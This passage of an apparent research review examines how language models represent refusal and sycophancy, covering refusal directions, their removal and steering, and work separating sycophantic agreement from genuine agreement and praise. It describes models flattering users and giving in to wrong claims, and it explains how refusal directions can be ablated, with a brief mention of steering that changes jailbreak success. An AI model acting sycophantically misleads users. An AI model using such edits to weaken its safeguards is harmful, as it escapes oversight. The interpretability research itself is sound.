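Real prompt sets also differ in topic and wording. Arditi and colleagues took their harmful instructions from safety benchmarks and their harmless ones from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reduced such differences with 213 sets of four prompts that share a topic and format. In each set, one prompt asks for something the model can't know, such as a fact about a fictional person, and another asks for something it should decline on safety or privacy grounds.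 The other two are controls, minimally edited versions of the first two that the model should answer. Averaging the differences within pairs gives the same result as subtracting one group's average from the other's, so the improvement comes entirely from the choice of prompts.

The two kinds of refusal moved the activations in similar directions. At the layer where the directions were most similar, their cosine was between 0.70 and 0.79 in all six models tested. Son and colleagues also split each direction, scaled to length 1, into a shared part of length 0.92 to 0.95 and a type-specific part of length 0.32 to 0.39. These lengths follow from the cosine c as √((1 + c)/2) and √((1 − c)/2), so they are not additional evidence.

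In a separate test, a classifier trained to tell safety refusals from their controls was right on 80 to 86 percent of the knowledge prompts, while one trained on the knowledge prompts was right on only 58 to 63 percent of the safety prompts. Son and colleagues conclude that the safety direction captures more of what the two types of refusal share. But accuracy depends on where a classifier's cutoff falls, so a shift in average activation between the two types could explain part of the gap.

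Son and colleagues describe refusal as a process in which a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason in later layers. The requests for unknowable facts are harmless, so the shared part is unlikely to represent harm. But it could represent a more general problem with the request rather than a commitment to refuse. The prompts can't distinguish these possibilities because the researchers kept only the sets in which all six models refused both requests and answered both controls. This removed cases in which a model answered a request or refused a control, which could have separated the reason for refusing from the refusal itself.

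### Many directions with the same effect

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradient descent to search for directions that control refusal, with a penalty for changing the model's answers to harmless requests. They found cones of such directions. A cone consists of a few directions at right angles to one another and every mixture of them with non-negative weights. Cones with up to five dimensions influenced refusal in all the models they tested, although some directions in the larger cones had weaker effects.

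A model can have many directions that increase refusal even if it has only one refusal mechanism. Suppose the refusal score is the dot product w·h, where h is the activation and w = (0.71, 0.71). The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, yet moving the activation one unit along either raises the score by 0.71. Moving it along any other direction that has a positive dot product with w also raises the score.

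Wollschläger and colleagues therefore asked whether refusal directions act independently. Suppose a researcher removes a direction v of length 1 from an activation x. The reading along another direction r becomes

r·(x − (v·x)v) = r·x − (v·x)(r·v)

If r and v are at right angles, r·v is 0, so an edit along v doesn't change the reading along r at the edited layer. It can still change the reading in later layers, because they can use v to compute what they write along r. To test for this, researchers trained a refusal direction at right angles to the difference-of-means direction. Removing either direction weakened the other in later layers.

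### Representational independence

This result led Wollschläger and colleagues to a stricter definition. Two directions λ and μ are representationally independent if, at every layer l under study,

cos(x_l, λ) = cos(x_l without μ, λ) and cos(x_l, μ) = cos(x_l without λ, μ)

Here "x_l without μ" is the activation at layer l after removing μ at that layer and all earlier ones. In other words, removing one direction doesn't change how closely the activations point along the other, even after later layers process the change.

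Removing a direction also shortens the activation, which can change its cosine with a second direction even when its component along that second direction stays the same. For example, the activation (3, 4) has a cosine of 0.6 with the first axis. Removing the second coordinate raises that cosine to 1, although the first coordinate is still 3. The effect is small when the removed direction accounts for little of the activation's length. Wollschläger and colleagues trained directions to keep the changes in cosine small at the last token of harmful prompts, so the independence they report is approximate and specific to those prompts.

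Zero correlation and conditional independence are properties of the unedited model on natural prompts, whereas representational independence concerns how removing one direction affects the other. Unlike the conditional tests described earlier, its definition doesn't involve refusal.

The next table compares the three properties in toy models. In the last row, U is a feature distributed symmetrically around zero.

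| Toy model | Correlation of the two features | Representationally independent? | Does the first feature add information about refusal once the second is known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: X1 and X2 are in the same layer, and the score is X1 | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| A later layer computes X2 from X1, and the score is X2 | 0.9 | No | No |
| A later layer computes U² from U, and the score is U² | 0 | No | No |

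The first answer in the third column assumes that the directions are at right angles, that no later layer computes one feature from the other, and that the shortening effect is negligible.

Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions that each influenced refusal and were approximately independent of one another and of the difference-of-means direction. In Gemma 2 2B, the effects built up when they edited several of these directions together. They conclude that multiple independent mechanisms drive refusal. The evidence suggests separate routes, but these could still lead to a single decision, as in case B, where X1 and X2 are independent in this sense and both feed the same score.

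Searching for directions that produce an effect may also find mechanisms that the model rarely uses, like the dormant unit in Makelov and colleagues' network. Wollschläger and colleagues partly address this concern by showing that input text can change the reading along one of their independent directions. But they had to optimize the text to do this, so the experiment doesn't show how much the direction contributes on ordinary prompts. They also note that they trained all their directions on the same target responses, which may have limited the search to mechanisms that are not fully distinct.

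### Evidence that harm comes first

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues collected harmful instructions that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused, and compared their activations with those of refused harmful instructions and accepted harmless ones. The activations for the mismatched prompts grouped by harmfulness at the last token of the user's instruction, but by refusal at the last token of the full prompt, after the formatting tokens that follow the instruction.

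Zhao and colleagues raise another possible explanation for the second pattern. The final token might still encode harmfulness, and the model might have refused some harmless prompts because it misclassified them. To separate the two concepts, they took one direction from each position and tested each on a different question. They described a user's request, asked whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". When the request was harmless, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

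On harmless requests, the unchanged answer is weak evidence that the refusal direction doesn't affect how the model classifies harm, because "No" is both the correct answer and a word that the direction might promote. Harmful requests are more informative. In the slides for *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the refusal direction leads the model to answer "No" even about making a bomb. Adding a refusal signal is unlikely to make a bomb seem harmless, so the direction probably promotes the word itself. One of the researchers wrote in an online discussion of the paper that "refusal direction" is mainly a functional name and that its effect may be shallower than a decision to decline. The harmfulness and refusal directions still push the answer in opposite ways, so they can't be interchangeable.

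In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions had a cosine of only about 0.1. They came from different token positions, so some of the difference may reflect how the model encodes position or formatting. Other studies report a similar separation. *HARC* (2026) works with separate harmfulness and refusal directions in five model families. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examines a multilingual model in which harmful and harmless prompts are easiest to tell apart at layer 9. The change in activations that accompanies refusal grows in length from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18, and its cosine with the harm direction never exceeds 0.10 in absolute value.

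Refusal can depend on harm even when the cosine between their directions is near zero, because a layer can read from one direction and write to another. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested for such a link in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used gradients to find the SAE latents that mattered most for refusing seven categories of harmful request. They labeled the latents that mattered in every category "refusal" and the rest "harm".

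Yeo and colleagues edited the harm latents and measured the refusal latents at the formatting tokens at the end of the prompt, where they are most active. The edit reduced the refusal latents' activation by 48 percent in Gemma and 51 percent in Llama, while editing a random set of latents 100 times as large reduced it by only 5 and 19 percent. This supports a chain from harm to refusal, but about half of the activation remained, so it must have had other sources or the edit must have missed some harm latents.

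The labels are also less certain than the dependence between the two groups. This procedure would label a latent for general danger as a refusal latent, because such a latent would matter in every category. Yeo and colleagues also considered only latents whose directions were close to the difference-of-means refusal direction. If the harmfulness direction is nearly orthogonal to the refusal direction, as in Llama 2, this could exclude many harm latents.

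### How conditioning on the later link hides the earlier one

A conditional measure gives the "harmful request" feature (X1) no credit if its whole effect on refusal passes through a later feature that the measure conditions on, as in the earlier example with layers 10 and 12. Suppose a later layer computes "about to refuse" (X2) as 0.9 times X1 plus independent contributions from other activations with a total variance of 0.19, and the refusal score equals X2. The two features then have the same variances and correlation as in the usual two-feature example.

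The table compares this chain with a model in which X1 and X2 merely occur together and the score is again X2.

| Quantity | X1 causes X2 | X1 only accompanies X2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of X1 with the score | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Conditional importance of X1 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional importance of X2 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Change in score when X1 rises by 1 and X2 can respond | 0.9 | 0 |
| Change in score when X1 rises by 1 and X2 stays fixed | 0 | 0 |

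A correct conditional independence test would treat X1 as null in both models, however many prompts the researcher collected. Conditional Shapley values would also be the same in both, 0.405 for X1 and 0.595 for X2. Only editing X1 and letting X2 respond shows whether X1 causes refusal or is merely correlated with it.

Suppose X1 also has a weak direct effect on the score, so that the score is X2 + 0.1·X1. Raising X1 by one unit now raises the score by 0.9 through X2 and by 0.1 directly, for a total of 1. With X2 fixed, only the 0.1 remains. The conditional importance of X1 is 0.1²·0.19 = 0.0019, which would make harm look almost irrelevant even though the model responds to it strongly.

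Yeo and colleagues' experiments provide a real example of this. When they edited Llama's harm latents but held the refusal latents at their original values, refusal changed little. When they let the refusal latents respond, the activation of those latents fell by half. The first result alone could have led someone to conclude that the harm latents didn't matter. In Gemma, editing the harm latents had more effect on refusal even with the refusal latents fixed, which Yeo and colleagues attribute to a more direct route from harm to refusal.

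Measurement error in the later link can also make harm appear to affect refusal directly. In the pure chain, suppose the researcher records X2 with added noise of variance 0.25, perhaps because an SAE latent captures only part of it. The conditional importance of X1 then rises from 0 to about 0.09, because X1 helps reconstruct the true value of X2. A positive score therefore doesn't prove that harm affects refusal directly.

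Researchers should choose which features to hold fixed based on the claim they are testing. To test whether the harm feature contributes to refusal at all, they should leave the later refusal features free to respond. Holding those features fixed tests only whether harm also acts in some other way. The later refusal step may itself consist of several latents. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that some refusal latents stay inactive unless earlier ones are suppressed, which is a form of the self-repair described above.

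### Splitting refusal by category

Harm features seem to vary more between types of risk than refusal features do. Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in the directions for harmfulness and refusal. *Harmfulness directions in Olmo* reports that the directions for different kinds of harm in Olmo 3 7B don't converge to a single direction, although they occupy a shared space.

Joad and colleagues computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of incomplete questions and of tasks the model can't perform. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, most pairs had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few were nearly at right angles. For most categories, they subtracted the same benign-prompt average from the category's average, which can make unrelated directions look similar. For example, if two category averages and the benign average are vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another,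 subtracting the benign average from each category average gives two directions with a cosine of 0.5. Cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 therefore don't prove that the categories share a component.

Steering provides better evidence of a common effect. Joad and colleagues steered three models with each of the 11 directions. In 32 of the 33 combinations of model and direction, steering at the main strengths tested made the model refuse both harmful and benign requests more often. The exception was Qwen-7B with the direction from incomplete questions. Gemma refused at least 92 percent of the requests with every direction, which left little room for differences between directions, but weaker steering gave a broadly similar pattern. The style of refusal did differ between directions. Directions from questions that treat the model as human produced replies about not being human, while directions from safety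 prompts produced warnings about harm or illegality.

Joad and colleagues attribute the common effect to a small core of SAE latents that many categories share, along with latents specific to certain subjects and styles. They selected latents by comparing harmful prompts that the model refused with benign prompts that it answered. These groups differ in both harmfulness and refusal, so the shared core may contain latents for either.

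Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, split refusal in Gemma-2-9B-IT into two categories. They fitted one linear classifier to separate harmful requests from ordinary questions and another to separate questions about the model's own instructions from the same ordinary questions. The two classifiers' directions, B1 and B2, had a cosine of 0.252 at layer 20. B1 had a cosine of 0.68 with the difference-of-means direction for harmful requests, and B2 had a cosine of 0.24 with it.

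Khindkar and Povarova interpret these cosines as a sign that the single refusal direction contains several components. The value of 0.68 doesn't support this well, because both directions come from the same comparison of harmful and ordinary prompts. It means that 46 percent of B1's squared length lies along the difference of means, and the other 54 percent may reflect differences between the two fitting methods rather than a second mechanism. Each group had only 10 prompts for fitting, while the activations had 3,584 dimensions, so many directions could separate the groups perfectly. Khindkar and Povarova acknowledge this and rely on edits for their main evidence.

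In one experiment, researchers added the difference-of-means direction for harmful requests while the model answered questions about its instructions. The model still refused most of them but used more content-safety language. The rate of terms such as "dangerous" and "illegal" rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, compared with 1.13 to 2.16 for random directions. The reverse edit on harmful requests raised the rate of phrases such as "as an AI" from 0.21 to 2.75 per 100 tokens.

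They conclude that the harmful-request direction carries much more information about the wording of refusals, but this depends on whether the effect is measured in absolute or relative terms. Its absolute effect was about three times that of the reverse edit (7.8 against 2.5 phrases per 100 tokens), but the reverse edit produced the larger relative rise (13-fold against 4-fold). The two measurements also used different lists of phrases, and each involved only 10 prompts.

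Khindkar and Povarova then ask whether the two categories use separate circuits or separate detectors that feed a shared refusal mechanism. They edited SAE latents aligned with each category at layers 9, 20 and 31. The latents for harmful requests had almost no effect on behavior at layer 9 but a clear one at layer 20, while the latents for questions about the model had modest effects at all three layers. Khindkar and Povarova take this difference as evidence for separate circuits.

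Two detectors at different depths could produce the same profiles even if they activated one shared mechanism. Two other results fit this explanation. At layer 31, editing the harmful-request latents also affected refusals of questions about the model. The strongest latents for harmful requests changed with depth, from instructions and chemical reactions at layer 9 to apologies and safety warnings at layer 31. A researcher could distinguish the two explanations by editing each category's early latents and measuring whether the same late refusal latents respond.

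## Sycophancy: separating it from agreement and praise

Sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or flattery, is harder to attribute than refusal because a language model uses much the same words to agree with a user whether the user is right or wrong. A latent that fires whenever the model endorses a user's mistake may represent agreement in general, and turning it down could make the model contradict users who are right.

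If a test contains only mistaken users, every agreement is also an error, so the test can't separate sycophancy from agreement in general. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem in a logic task. When the correct label was "contradiction", models that failed almost always answered "entailment". The difference in activations between failures and successes was therefore also a difference between the two labels, so steering with it might change only which label the model prefers.

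### Three behaviors on questions the model can answer

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) compares sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and sycophantic praise. If a user claims that 18 − 12 is 5 and the model repeats this answer, the agreement is sycophantic. If the user claims 6 and the model repeats it, the agreement is genuine. Sycophantic praise is exaggerated praise, such as "You are brilliant", whether or not the user's claim is correct.

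| | The model's answer is correct | The model's answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model agrees with the user | Genuine agreement | Sycophantic agreement |
| The model disagrees with the user | Correct disagreement | Incorrect disagreement |

A model that repeats a user's wrong answer may not know the right one. To exclude such cases, Vennemeyer and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered reliably when the user offered no opinion. The correct answer had to be at least 2.7 times as probable as the next best one, and at least 80 percent of 50 sampled answers had to be correct.

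They built nine data sets from arithmetic problems and simple facts, such as which country a city is in. In each, they independently varied whether the user's claim was correct and whether the response contained praise. No objective standard separates deserved praise from flattery, so they made all the praise clearly excessive. For example, one response calls a user introduced as a mathematics professor brilliant for a claim about 18 − 12.

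### Where the directions separate

For each behavior, Vennemeyer and colleagues computed the difference between the mean activation on examples that showed it and the mean on all the others. They took the activations from the token that ends the response. A direction found there can correspond to a property of the finished answer without being what caused the model to give it.

AUROC measures how well each direction identified its behavior. It is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. In Qwen3-30B, the two agreement directions reached only about 0.6 to 0.8 in layers 5 to 15, but more than 0.97 in layers 20 to 30. Praise was separable by layer 8.

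Early layers distinguished agreement from disagreement much better than they distinguished sycophantic from genuine agreement. In Llama-3.3-70B, early activations identified 99.8 percent of disagreements, but only 58 percent of sycophantic agreements and 49 percent of genuine ones. In late layers, accuracy rose to 93 percent for sycophantic agreements and 94 percent for genuine ones.

The angles between the directions changed in the same way. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 in layers 2 to 10, which fell to about 0.07 by layer 25 and rose again from layer 30. The praise direction had a cosine similarity below 0.2 with both at every layer.

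A cosine near zero doesn't mean that the two kinds of agreement share nothing. Suppose the activation contains a vector a when the model agrees and −a when it disagrees, plus a vector r when its answer is correct and −r when it is wrong, with a and r at right angles. If the four cells of the table are equally common, the direction for sycophantic agreement is proportional to a − r and the one for genuine agreement to a + r. Their cosine is

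(|a|² − |r|²) / (|a|² + |r|²)

This equals 0.99 when r is 7 percent as long as a, and 0.07 when r is 93 percent as long. The measured fall could therefore mean that later layers add information about correctness while both directions keep the same agreement component.

### Steering and removing the directions

Vennemeyer and colleagues then steered with each direction. The table gives the average change across layers, in percentage points.

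| Model | Steered direction | Change in that behavior | Largest change in another behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
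| Llama-3.1-8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

The side effects are small, but for the two kinds of agreement, the starting rates left little room for any. Because of the knowledge filter, the unsteered model agreed with nearly every correct claim and almost no wrong one. The researchers therefore pushed sycophantic agreement up and genuine agreement down. A single agreement feature could produce the same results. Raising it would increase agreement with wrong claims but could barely increase agreement with correct ones, which was already near its maximum. Lowering it would reduce agreement with correct claims but could barely reduce agreement with wrong ones, which was already near zero.

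A harder test without the filter left more room for steering to change the rates of agreement. On 2,451 questions about common misconceptions, Qwen3-30B agreed with misinformation in 49.8 percent of its responses and with true claims in 6.2 percent. Steering against sycophantic agreement lowered agreement with misinformation by 4.5 points and agreement with true claims by 0.2 points. Steering toward genuine agreement raised them by 0.9 and 2.9 points, respectively. This is better evidence that sycophantic and genuine agreement can be steered separately, although the effects are small.

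In conversations where a user keeps pressing a false belief, steering toward sycophantic agreement made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 for steering toward genuine agreement. But the number of times the model changed its position rose by similar amounts, 0.14 and 0.10.

Vennemeyer and colleagues also removed each behavior's directions from the activations in turn and tested whether all three behaviors were still detectable. Detection of the removed behavior fell to about chance, which is nearly guaranteed when the score uses the deleted directions. The other behaviors remained detectable, although removing genuine agreement weakened detection of sycophantic agreement in layers 1 to 10. This pattern also fits a shared agreement component, because deleting a + r doesn't change a reading along a − r when those directions are at right angles.

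### Breaking the correlation by design

If every prompt contains a wrong claim, the data fill only two cells of the first table, sycophantic agreement and correct disagreement. The difference between their averages is 2a − 2r, which mixes agreement with error, and no regression on those prompts could separate the two. Adding prompts with correct claims fills the other two cells. The top row's average minus the bottom row's is then 2a, because correctness cancels out.

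A researcher with unbalanced data can instead regress the activations on both labels, agreement and correctness. This requires examples of every combination of the two labels, and the estimates become less precise as the labels become more correlated. At a correlation of 0.9, 1,000 prompts give estimates only about as precise as those from 190 balanced prompts. The regression also assumes that the effects of agreement and correctness add up, unless it includes an interaction term.

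Crossing the labels also can't always show whether a model has a dedicated signal for sycophantic agreement. If the model never replaces one wrong answer with another, whether it agreed and whether it was correct together determine whether the user was right. A dedicated signal could then produce the same four averages as separate signals for agreement, error and a mistaken user.

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) tested how much adjusting a direction can recover the steering performance lost to skewed data. They computed directions for ten concepts from balanced data, then from data in which about 90 percent of the examples came from one group of topics. With the skewed data, the unadjusted direction had a cosine of 0.85 with the topic direction, and its steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Deleting the topic direction,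 which requires topic labels, raised the score to 0.583. Their own method reached 0.543 without topic labels by keeping only directions along which the target concept varied more than the other concepts did. Topic was not part of the target concepts in this experiment, but agreement is part of sycophantic agreement, so deleting an agreement direction could also delete part of the target.

A different control separates the user's opinion from the choice of answer. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, gave Llama-3.1-8B multiple-choice questions with and without a wrong opinion from the user. In a third version, the user stated no opinion, but the correct answer had a different letter. Adding the wrong opinion and changing the correct letter both made the model output a new letter, but only the response to the opinion was sycophantic.

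They copied the last token's activation from the ordinary run into each altered run. In the relabeled run, this restored the original letter only from layer 17 onward. In the run with an opinion, copying began to restore the letter around layer 12, so the opinion had reached the last token before the model selected an answer. A small set of attention heads in the earlier layers had an effect only when the user stated an opinion. Ablating them removed most of the sycophantic agreement but barely reduced accuracy on questions without an opinion.

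The same heads mattered when the questions had no answer letters, but different heads mattered for "Are you sure?", which names no alternative answer. The early heads seem to carry the user's stated belief. A model also needs that information to benefit from a correct suggestion, so testing accuracy only on prompts without a user opinion is an incomplete check for side effects.

### Edits that also reduce appropriate agreement

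In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) tested this kind of side effect by presenting Llama-3-8B with both sides of each topic. If the model agrees both that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats, it is following the user. Buchan steered the model with the difference between its mean activations for disagreement and agreement, measured just before it answered.

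Agreement on topics where the model had endorsed both sides fell by 89 percent. Agreement with correct factual statements, such as that the Earth is round, also fell, by 14 percent, so the direction wasn't specific to sycophancy. Buchan considers the starting rates, 93 and 96 percent, close enough to rule out a uniform push toward disagreement. But rates near 100 percent don't show how strongly a model favors an answer, so a uniform push could still have unequal effects.

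The activations differed between the two kinds of agreement. The main directions of variation for each kind overlapped less (0.15) than those for random splits of the same data (0.32), but the steering direction lay almost equally in both sets of directions.

Training a model to resist pressure can also make it less responsive to evidence. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) distinguish abandoning a correct answer under unsupported pushback from correcting a wrong answer after seeing evidence. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B to resist pushback on a fact-checking task, unsupported changes fell by 33 points, but evidence-based corrections fell by 49 to 54.

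On one data set, the 50 neurons with the largest estimated effects on yielding to pressure and the 50 with the largest on updating on evidence had 32 to 45 in common, depending on the model. The activation shifts for the two behaviors had cosines of 0.40 to 0.84 across models and data sets. But Ma and colleagues computed both shifts by subtracting a run with no follow-up message, so both include the effect of receiving any second message from the user. That would raise the cosine even if pressure and evidence otherwise worked differently. Making the two directions orthogonal before steering helped only modestly. Steering then improved updating without increasing yielding in 10 of 36 settings, up from 5.

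### Praise of the person and praise of the work

Praise has a similar problem of appropriate and inappropriate cases. In June 2026, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, replaced the earlier all-or-nothing label with a measure of excess. For a given type of praise, let P be the amount in a response and W the amount the user's contribution deserves. The excess is

X = max(0, P − W), where W = α·σ(β₀ + β₁·(V − E))

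V is the quality of the contribution, E is the quality expected of that user, and σ is the logistic function, which keeps W bounded. The researchers fitted the other numbers to human judgments. On new responses, the measure agreed with human judgments much better than a GPT-5.4 grader did (AUROC 0.92 against 0.70).

By this measure, 12 percent of responses from Claude Sonnet 4.6 contained excessive praise, as did 15 percent from GPT-5.4, 29 percent from Qwen3-30B and 32 percent from DeepSeek V4 Flash. Rates depended heavily on the subject. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate was 42 percent on moral reasoning and 1.3 percent on economics.

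Most of the excessive praise in all four models was for outcomes, such as "That is a strong argument", rather than for the person or their effort. This narrows what the 2025 experiments establish, because they measured praise of the person, by having the model complete "you are" and classifying the adjective. Calling a user's argument strong is closer to endorsing its conclusion, so a direction for outcome praise might overlap more with agreement. The new measure would let researchers vary deserved and actual praise separately, much as the earlier study did with correctness and agreement.

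### Directions for correlated traits

Anthropic's persona vectors (2025) are activation directions for character traits. An automated pipeline takes a description of a trait, generates contrasting responses, and computes the direction from them. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) lists seven vectors, for evil, sycophancy, hallucination, optimism, impoliteness, apathy and humor. The traits may be correlated even though each has its own vector, since text written to be sycophantic may also be more optimistic or more polite.

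Later work found overlaps between trait directions. In preliminary results on small models, *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025) reports that the sycophancy direction was most similar to the one for extraversion. But the similarity between two directions is a poor guide to how much steering with one trait will change the other. In *PERSONA* (2026), the vectors for "nervous" and "careless" had a correlation of 0.60, yet steering with "nervous" changed carelessness only 18 percent as much as it changed nervousness.

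Researchers can reduce the overlap by fitting the directions differently or by removing what they share. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) obtained directions with little overlap by regressing each trait's score on the activations. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) instead forced the trait directions to be orthogonal, which made steering much less effective. The paper attributes this to some traits relying on shared structure that the model needs for coherent text.

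### Whether refusal and sycophancy share latents

In a small experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a researcher looked for latents that contribute to both refusal and sycophancy. The researcher studied refusal by comparing harmful and harmless requests, and sycophancy by comparing exam questions the model answered confidently with the same questions followed by a statement that three other AIs had agreed on a wrong answer.

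At each layer from 7 to 25, the researcher kept the SAE latents whose directions resembled the difference of means for refusal or for sycophancy, then used integrated gradients to estimate each latent's effect on the output. The refusal effects peaked at layer 11 and the sycophancy effects at layer 18. The two behaviors shared none of their top 20 latents at any layer.

As a check, the method recovered four refusal latents that Yeo and colleagues had identified. The top refusal latent reached activations of 22 to 24 on harmful requests but no more than about 3 on harmless ones, even with similar vocabulary. The top sycophancy latent was less clear. It averaged 1.02 with the pressure statement and 0.10 without it at the same token position, but it also fired on mathematical notation.

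The lack of overlap is weak evidence of separate mechanisms. In the results reported by layer, no list had more than nine latents, and only five of the eleven layers had latents for both behaviors. Two lists that short, drawn from a dictionary of tens of thousands, would rarely overlap by chance. Keeping only latents similar to each behavior's direction made overlap even less likely. The SAEs came from the base model rather than the instruction-tuned one, and the experiment didn't test links between layers. It also had no prompts in which the other AIs agreed on the correct answer, so the sycophancy latents might represent agreement or peer pressure in general.

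Two behaviors can also affect each other without sharing a latent. Buchan cites a finding that steering vectors for traits such as sycophancy change how often attempts to bypass a model's safety training succeed. The size of the change depended on how similar each vector was to the refusal direction.

### What separate steering leaves unproved

As with refusal, different directions can produce the same change in behavior. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, steered two models with vectors for critical roles such as "skeptic" and "judge". These vectors were nearly at right angles to one built specifically for sycophancy, yet on average they reduced sycophancy 68 percent as much as that vector did in Gemma 2 27B and 98 percent as much in Qwen 3 32B. In Qwen, random vectors also reduced sycophancy, so part of the effect there may not depend on direction. Kelkar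 and colleagues caution that the vectors' separate geometry does not show that they act through separate mechanisms downstream.

How separate two kinds of sycophancy are can also differ between models. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) compared giving in on facts with giving in on opinions. The directions for the two behaviors had a cosine similarity of 0.84 in Gemma-3-12B and −0.11 in Llama-3.1-8B. In Llama, the factual direction changed factual sycophancy by 22 points and the opinion direction changed it by 11, so their effects overlapped even though the directions were nearly orthogonal.

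Selective steering also doesn't require a feature dedicated to sycophancy. Suppose a model has only two general features, x for agreeing and y for giving the correct answer. The score for repeating a wrong claim is x − y, because doing so agrees with the user but gives an incorrect answer. The score for repeating a correct claim is x + y. Raising x by 1 and lowering y by 1 adds 2 to the first score and leaves the second unchanged. Lowering both features by 1 subtracts 2 from the second score and leaves the first unchanged. A researcher could thus steer sycophantic and genuine agreement independently in a model that has no separate feature for either.

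Some evidence suggests that a general correctness signal is involved. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, found that many of the attention heads that respond most to a user's wrong opinion also respond most to false statements presented alone. Some of this overlap is expected, because both comparisons contrast a false statement with a true one. More direct evidence comes from silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B, which raised sycophancy from 28 to 81 percent while factual accuracy stayed near 70 percent. Those heads therefore helped the model resist wrong claims, as y does in the toy model.

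A researcher could test for a dedicated sycophancy feature by steering the agreement and correctness directions separately, on questions where the model agrees with right and wrong users about half the time. In the toy model, raising x increases both genuine and sycophantic agreement, while raising y increases genuine agreement but reduces sycophantic agreement. A dedicated sycophancy feature would have to change agreement with wrong claims while x and y stayed fixed.
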